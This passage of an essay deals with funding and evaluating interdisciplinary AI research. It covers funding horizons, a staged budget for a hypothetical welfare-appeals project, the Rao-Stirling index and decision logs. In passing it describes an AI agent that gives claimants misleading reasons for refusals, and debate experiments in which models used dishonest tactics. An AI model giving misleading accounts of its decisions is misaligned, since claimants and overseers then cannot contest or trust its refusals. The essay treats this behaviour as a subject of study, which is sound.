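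Sweden's WASP-HS programme funds humanities and social science research on AI. The Wallenberg foundations planned it to run from 2019 to 2028, and much of its money goes to doctoral students and new research groups. A decade is long enough for a student to finish a thesis and then lead a project. However, WASP-HS runs alongside WASP, a much bigger technical programme, so its long funding doesn't guarantee that its researchers work with engineers.

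The UK AI Security Institute's systemic safety grants are at the other extreme. The first round offered up to £200,000 per project to study how AI affects the wider systems it operates in. At £8,000 a person-month, the maximum pays six people for about four months. That is enough for a lawyer and an engineer to find out whether they work well together, which is a sensible first step, but not enough to finish the contestability test.

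Nobody has compared what happened to the researchers in these programmes, or compared any of the programmes with a similar one that had shorter funding. The programmes are evidence that this kind of work can be funded for a long time, but not that longer funding produces better work.

### Long horizons in a fast field

ARIA's cancellation is a good argument against long commitments. The original plan, from early 2024, was partly obsolete in less than two years. If the agency had signed a four-year contract for the machine-learning systems at the start, it would have spent £18 million on abilities that the large AI companies were about to develop anyway. It could move the money because it hadn't yet picked a winner, though this was hard on the teams that had spent three and a half months on proposals.

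The programme's social questions lasted better than its technical ones. In 2024 the agency asked how to combine the preferences of people who disagree about risk, and how to hold organisations accountable for what they deploy. In 2026 Ammann asks both questions again, and also asks whether a regulator can trust a proof that somebody else produced and how people will contest decisions once institutions rely on these tools. This is one programme, and the people who wrote the second plan had worked on the first, so they may have kept questions they already liked. Still, it makes sense that the social questions lasted, since a legal duty can stay in force after a particular model is replaced.

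Some parts of the welfare project will go out of date faster than others. A measurement of how often one agent gives misleading reasons may be out of date when its developer releases the next version. The simulated office should last longer, if the engineer can plug a new agent into it. Only a court or a parliament can change the duty to give reasons, and claimants who are afraid to appeal in year one will probably still be afraid in year four. Speed therefore matters mostly for particular experiments, and the people need longer funding because they take longest to train and are hardest to replace. A funder can commit to the six people for four years and let them choose experiments a few months at a time.

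One reasonable objection is that four years of guaranteed money could protect a team that has stopped being useful, and that a funder that can't end a grant can't correct its mistakes. Manso's model doesn't answer this objection, because it deals with researchers who have no results yet. ARIA stopped for a different reason, because the world had changed. If researchers know that the funder will stop them early only when the question no longer needs answering, they can still take risks in the first year.

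A funder disappointed with a team's results could claim that the question has become outdated, so the grant agreement should list the events that would end the project early. For the welfare project, these might be the agency giving up on automated refusals or a new law requiring a caseworker to approve each refusal. Someone outside both the funder and the team should decide whether such an event has happened.

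### A staged budget for the welfare project

At $10,000 a person-month, six people cost $2.88 million over four years. The funder could release the money in four stages:

| Months | Main work | Person-months | Staff cost | Review at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | Interviews, appeal counts, the simulated office and a small first round of the contestability test | 72 | $720,000 | Is the question still open, and do both sides still need the answer? |
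| 13–30 | The full contestability test, with first results for the agency | 108 | $1,080,000 | Are the results sound, and has the work of one side changed the work of the other? |
| 31–42 | Redesigning the appeal process with claimants | 72 | $720,000 | None, unless the plan has changed |
| 43–48 | Finishing the trial, publishing, and handing over the simulated office | 36 | $360,000 | Final report |

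The first review should be lenient, as it is at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. At month 12 a mixed team is probably still in its lag, so the funder shouldn't ask for publications, but it could ask to see the first contestability form, the log of decisions and one experiment that the team changed after a discussion. The second review can be stricter. The Hughes institute asks investigators for only their five best papers from the past five years, and a similar limit would discourage the six team members from splitting one result into several thin articles. The reviewers need to include at least one technical and one social researcher, for the reasons Bammer gives.

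The funder should set aside the last $360,000 on the first day and pay it whatever happens. If the project runs to the end, that money pays for the final six months. If the funder ends the project early after a review, it pays for six months in which people can finish their papers, deposit the data and look for other jobs. At the start, the team can count on 18 months of funding, as ARIA's teams could. Once it passes the first review, it can count on 36 months, and after passing the second, on all 48. If the project stops at month 12, the funder will have spent $1.08 million, which is 37.5% of the staff budget.

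The team also needs money for reruns when new AI models come out, which a reserve of 10%, or $288,000, could cover. Suppose there are two reruns a year, or eight in all. If the engineer has built the simulated office so that agents are easy to swap, each rerun might take half a person-month, and all eight would cost $40,000. If he has built it around one company's agent, each might take three person-months, and the total of $240,000 would use up most of the reserve. It is worth asking him about the design before the first payment.

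Each time a new model comes out, the team could first rerun the same 60 old cases. If the old agent gave a misleading reason in 17 of them and the new one does so in 15, the project can carry on as planned. If the new agent does so in only one, the search for hidden grounds has become much less useful, and the team should move those person-months to the claimants who phone the office and never send a letter. The sociologist would already know who they are, because she would have had a year to find them before anyone asked her for a result.

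## Checking whether the work is integrated

At the month-12 review, the welfare project's funder will want to know whether it is paying for one team or for six people who share a grant. The funder can't tell from publication counts, because a mixed team publishes little at first. The National Academies committee found that evaluations of science teams rely mostly on publications and give too little attention to how the teams function and how membership affects people. It wants funders to require an evaluation plan from every science team they support, with regular reviews of how the team works, what it produces and how it affects its members.

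### One indicator for each

Someone could ask the six team members twice a year whether they would choose to work together again. Researchers call this team viability, and a team can meet every target and still score badly on it. The average can hide a split in the team. If the three technical researchers answer 5 out of 5 and the three social researchers answer 2, the average is a tolerable 3.5. An outsider should collect the answers and tell the team only whether the two sides differ by more than a point, because with three people on each side, members could easily guess who said what.

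Longer questionnaires exist, but most were developed for teams outside science, and rewording them for scientists can make them less valid. The National Academies committee reports broad agreement on how to measure psychological safety, conflict and transactive memory, but not viability or cohesion.

A practical way to assess what the team produces is to count the outputs that someone outside the team has used and list the user of each. The committee counts software and datasets as outputs, as well as papers and patents. An agency running its own AI agent through the simulated welfare office would count as use, but a download wouldn't. Effects on policy can take years to appear, so a zero at month 18 means little.

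The welfare project could satisfy the agency and still leave its youngest member without a job. To check the project's effect on members, each of the six could ask their head of department once a year whether they are on course for their next post. The committee cites a 2024 study by Berkes and others, in which biomedical researchers who did interdisciplinary work early in their careers stopped publishing sooner than those who began within one discipline. People who choose such work early may differ in other ways, but the risk is serious enough to check.

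A team could do well on all three indicators even if the sociologist's findings never affected anything the engineer built. To measure that kind of influence, evaluators often look at the references in a team's papers.

### The Rao-Stirling index

Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, breaks diversity into variety (how many kinds of thing there are), balance (how evenly they are represented) and disparity (how different they are). The Rao-Stirling index combines all three. For a paper's references, it is

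D = Σ d<sub>ij</sub> p<sub>i</sub> p<sub>j</sub>

where p<sub>i</sub> and p<sub>j</sub> are the shares of references in fields i and j, and d<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between those fields, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The sum covers every pair of different fields.

Suppose that 60% of a paper's references are to machine learning, 30% to economics and 10% to philosophy:

- machine learning and economics, at a distance of 0.8, give 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.144
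- machine learning and philosophy, at 0.9, give 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.054
- economics and philosophy, at 0.6, give 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018

The total is 0.216. A paper that draws 60% of its references from machine learning and 40% from computer vision, two fields 0.1 apart, scores only 0.024.

Stirling counts each pair of fields once, but Rafols and Meyer (2009), in *Diversity and network coherence as indicators of interdisciplinarity*, count it twice, as machine learning with economics and as economics with machine learning, which doubles the first paper's score to 0.432. The doubled score is the average distance between two references picked at random, where two from the same field are at distance zero. Leahey and colleagues scored scientists' articles with the same index, written in terms of similarity, which would also give the first paper 0.432. Anyone who compares scores from two studies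 has to check which convention each one used.

The distances usually come from citation data. Rafols and Meyer treated two fields as close if their papers cited similar mixes of fields. By this method, general materials science was 0.035 from nanoscience and 0.19 from applied physics.

Weighting by distance makes the index less sensitive to how a database divides science into fields. If the database split machine learning into two fields of 30% each, 0.05 apart, the first paper's score would rise from 0.216 to about 0.221. Without distances, the same sum would rise from 0.27 to 0.36.

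### Why varied references don't prove integration

A team can cite economics in its introduction and then run the same experiments it would have run anyway, and its paper would still score 0.216. The score can also be too low. If the engineer rebuilds the simulated office because of the sociologist's unpublished interviews, but the paper cites only machine-learning work, the paper scores near zero even though the research is thoroughly integrated.

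Rafols and Meyer compared the index with what researchers told them about their work. They scored 12 papers from five Japanese projects on molecular motors, the proteins that produce movement in cells. The two papers with the highest diversity, 0.27 and 0.24 against an average of 0.17, came from a group that hadn't seemed more interdisciplinary than the others in interviews. This made them doubt the index, at least for single papers.

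The paper that most clearly joined separate research also scored low on the index, at 0.15 for diversity. In 1997 a doctoral student, Noji, brought together a laboratory that studied how cells produce energy and one that studied motors that move in a straight line. In the paper's reference list, the only link between the two groups' literatures was a weak one through a single long review. The score was probably low because both literatures fell into the same few broad biological categories.

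Rafols and Meyer therefore added a measure of coherence, or how much the works in a reference list cite the same sources. Noji's paper had the lowest coherence of the 12, so this measure did pick it out. Low coherence suggests that nobody had connected the cited literatures before, but it can't show how well the new paper connects them. The study covered only 12 papers from one specialty, so it demonstrates the method but barely tests it.

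Interdisciplinarity scores depend heavily on the formula used. *Consistency and validity of interdisciplinarity measures* (Wang and Schneider, 2018) applied 16 published measures, some in several versions, to 224 fields of science. Two versions of the Rao-Stirling index that differed only in how they calculated distance had a correlation of 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Nanoscience, which earlier researchers had often called highly interdisciplinary, ranked 3rd on one measure and 209th on another. A raw score is also hard to interpret by itself. One version of the index puts most fields between 0.9 and 1, so a score of 0.95 would be unremarkable.

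Mathematics ranked 221st when Wang and Schneider averaged the scores of individual papers, but 79th when they pooled all the field's references and calculated one score. Pooling could mislead the welfare project's funder into rewarding separate work in each field. Suppose the team publishes three papers that cite only law and three that cite only computing, with equal numbers of references, and the distance between the fields is 0.9. Each paper scores 0, so the average is 0, but the pooled references score 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225, slightly more than the paper that cited three fields.

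Scholars who work on these measures disagree about the remedy. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, argues that how to combine variety with balance was never settled for the Rao-Stirling index, and proposes measuring each component separately. Wang and Schneider don't think more measures of the same kind will help. The National Science Board's *Measuring cross disciplinarity using publication output* concludes that measures based on publications aren't suitable for comparing countries. The index is still useful as a quick warning. If a project promised integration and all its papers score near zero, the funder should ask why, but it should also check whether high-scoring work is integrated.

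### Did a finding change a decision?

A more direct check follows from what integration means. *Did a finding from one side change a decision on the other, and is it on record?* The welfare team already keeps a decision log, so it only needs to add what it had planned before it heard the finding. Three entries might look like this:

| Plan | Finding from the other side | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer: a decision is contestable if the letter gives a reason the claimant could rebut | Computer scientists: the agent still refuses after they correct the stated fact | The letter must state every ground that would be enough for refusal |
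| Engineer: simulate written appeals only | Sociologist: most of the people she interviewed phoned and never wrote | Add a phone line to the simulated office |
| Engineer: let a language model write all 600 appeal letters | Sociologist: real letters leave out dates and mix up problems | Write 100 of the 600 in the style of real letters |

People should write down the plan before they hear the finding. Otherwise, an engineer who adds a phone line because of the finding may sincerely believe he had always meant to include one.

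The log can also show who adapts to whom. Suppose that by month 18 it has 40 entries, and in 14 of them a finding from the other side changed the plan. If the social researchers adjusted to what the simulation could do in 12 of those 14, they are doing nearly all the adapting. *Betweenness and diversity in journal citation networks as measures of interdisciplinarity* describes the extreme case of such imbalance as one discipline working in the service of another. This may be fine for a project that needed a lawyer to check its wording, but the welfare project had a different aim.

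A team that knows the funder is counting changes could log trivial ones, such as a renamed column. A change can also make the study worse, and a good exchange may change nothing because the finding confirms the plan, so the team should also record consultations that changed nothing. At each review, one technical and one social researcher from outside the project could pick ten entries at random and ask whether the study would have given a different answer without the change. For example, the change to the letters would pass easily if the agent reversed far fewer of its wrong refusals when the letters were untidy.

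Nobody has tested whether teams with more such entries do better research. But the check fits the closing chapter of the National Academies report, which recommends that evaluators look beyond what is easy to count and suggests studying how collaborations adapt scientific concepts. It also works on past projects. The OpenAI team that studied debate with human judges would pass, because it added cross-examination in response to the dishonest tactics it saw and published an account of this.

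### Signs of failure in the welfare project

The timings below come from the project's own plan. Researchers haven't studied when mixed teams start to show such signs.

| Month | Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The log contains no decision that a finding from the other side changed | The interviews have only just begun |
| 6 | When members list whom they would consult on the next three decisions, nobody names anyone from the other side | The next three decisions are all pooled tasks |
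| 6 | The social researchers have started to miss the Tuesday meetings | Fieldwork falls on Tuesdays |
| 18 | The definition of a contestable decision is the same as in the grant proposal | None that is likely, since the first round of testing should have challenged it |
| 18 | Box 8 of the form, where the lawyer and the engineer record how their readings differ, is blank in every case | Their readings really do agree |
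| 18 | Every draft paper has authors from one side only | Members are writing for their own fields first, as the charter allows |
| 36 | Readers could delete the social half of the joint paper without affecting the technical results, or the reverse | None, if the paper reports the contestability test |
| 36 | The agency has decided whether agents may refuse claims and didn't ask for the results | A minister brought the decision forward |
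| 36 | A junior member has no publication that their own field values | A journal is slow |

Most of the innocent explanations are easy to check. If box 8 is always blank, the lawyer and the engineer can repeat the trial they did before adopting the form, in which they worked through five cases separately. If their answers match, the blank boxes are a good sign. If they don't, the two have been copying each other's readings, or one of them has stopped filling in the form properly.

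Having no publications at month 6 is normal for a mixed team, so it isn't on the list. Arguments aren't on the list either, because a team that argues over its definition at month 6 is probably in better shape than one that has never discussed it.

The checks at months 6 and 18 leave time to act before the funder's reviews at months 12 and 30. At month 6, the usual fix is a small joint task, such as putting ten invented claims through the whole process with everyone in the room. At month 18, the team may have to admit that the contestability test isn't working as a joint task. It could then ask the funder to pay for the interviews, the appeal counts and the legal comparison as separate studies, which would still be useful. By month 36 it is too late to integrate much, and the remaining money is better spent on handing over the simulated office and helping the junior members find work.

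### Five AI efforts compared

The same questions apply to AI efforts that have tried to bring different kinds of researchers together. In the table, the two sides are technical and social researchers unless otherwise noted. "Unknown" means that public accounts don't answer the question.

| Effort | Shared problem | Translators | Funding horizon | Shared documents | Accountable to both sides | Published evaluation |
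|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS fellowship | Partly: a project must interest a mentor in AI alignment, and few concern society | Unknown; mentors may do some of this | About three months per fellow | Unknown | Unknown; mentors come from AI alignment | Yes, by the organisers |
| ARIA's grants to social researchers | Partly: the technical work needed risk limits, but some intended users of the results disappeared | Unknown | Up to 18 months | Planned, as specifications and bylaws; use unknown | No: ARIA judged the projects | None on ARIA's pages |
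| International AI Safety Report | Yes: what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how to manage them | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, the report itself | Partly, to researchers and governments; unknown for technical and social researchers | Unknown |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | Broad: it has a shared cause but no joint research question | Unknown | Unknown | Little beyond a public call to action | Unknown; depends on its members' powers | Unknown |
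| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | Unknown | Unknown | Ten years from 2016 | Unknown | Unknown; part of a university institute since 2023 | Unknown |

The table can't rank the five efforts, because they do different jobs. A conference doesn't need a ten-year grant, and a report that reviews existing evidence may not need anyone to change an experiment. The table does show how little an outsider can learn about them. The effort with the longest known funding has the most unknowns, and PIBBSS, the one with published evaluations, works in stints of about three months. PIBBSS deserves credit for publishing its retrospectives, but they mostly report fellows' progress, mentors' ratings and lasting collaborations. A mentor can rate a fellow highly even if the fellow's findings changed nothing in the mentor's own research.

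Every row has "unknown" under translators. Some of the five efforts probably have people who do this work without the title, which participants at the Gothenburg workshop said often happens. If so, those efforts depend on people whom outsiders can't identify and whose work may not be in the budget.

Some of the gaps would take little work to fill. Advisers comment on each draft of the International AI Safety Report, so the report could publish how many comments from social scientists, and how many from computer scientists, led to a changed finding. The association could ask people who attended both of its conferences to name one thing they did differently because of the first. The Cambridge centre has a decade of publications, so someone could pick 20 joint papers and ask each author what they would have done without the others. Authors would tend to overstate their co-authors' influence,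 so the interviewer should ask for the draft or email in which the plan changed.
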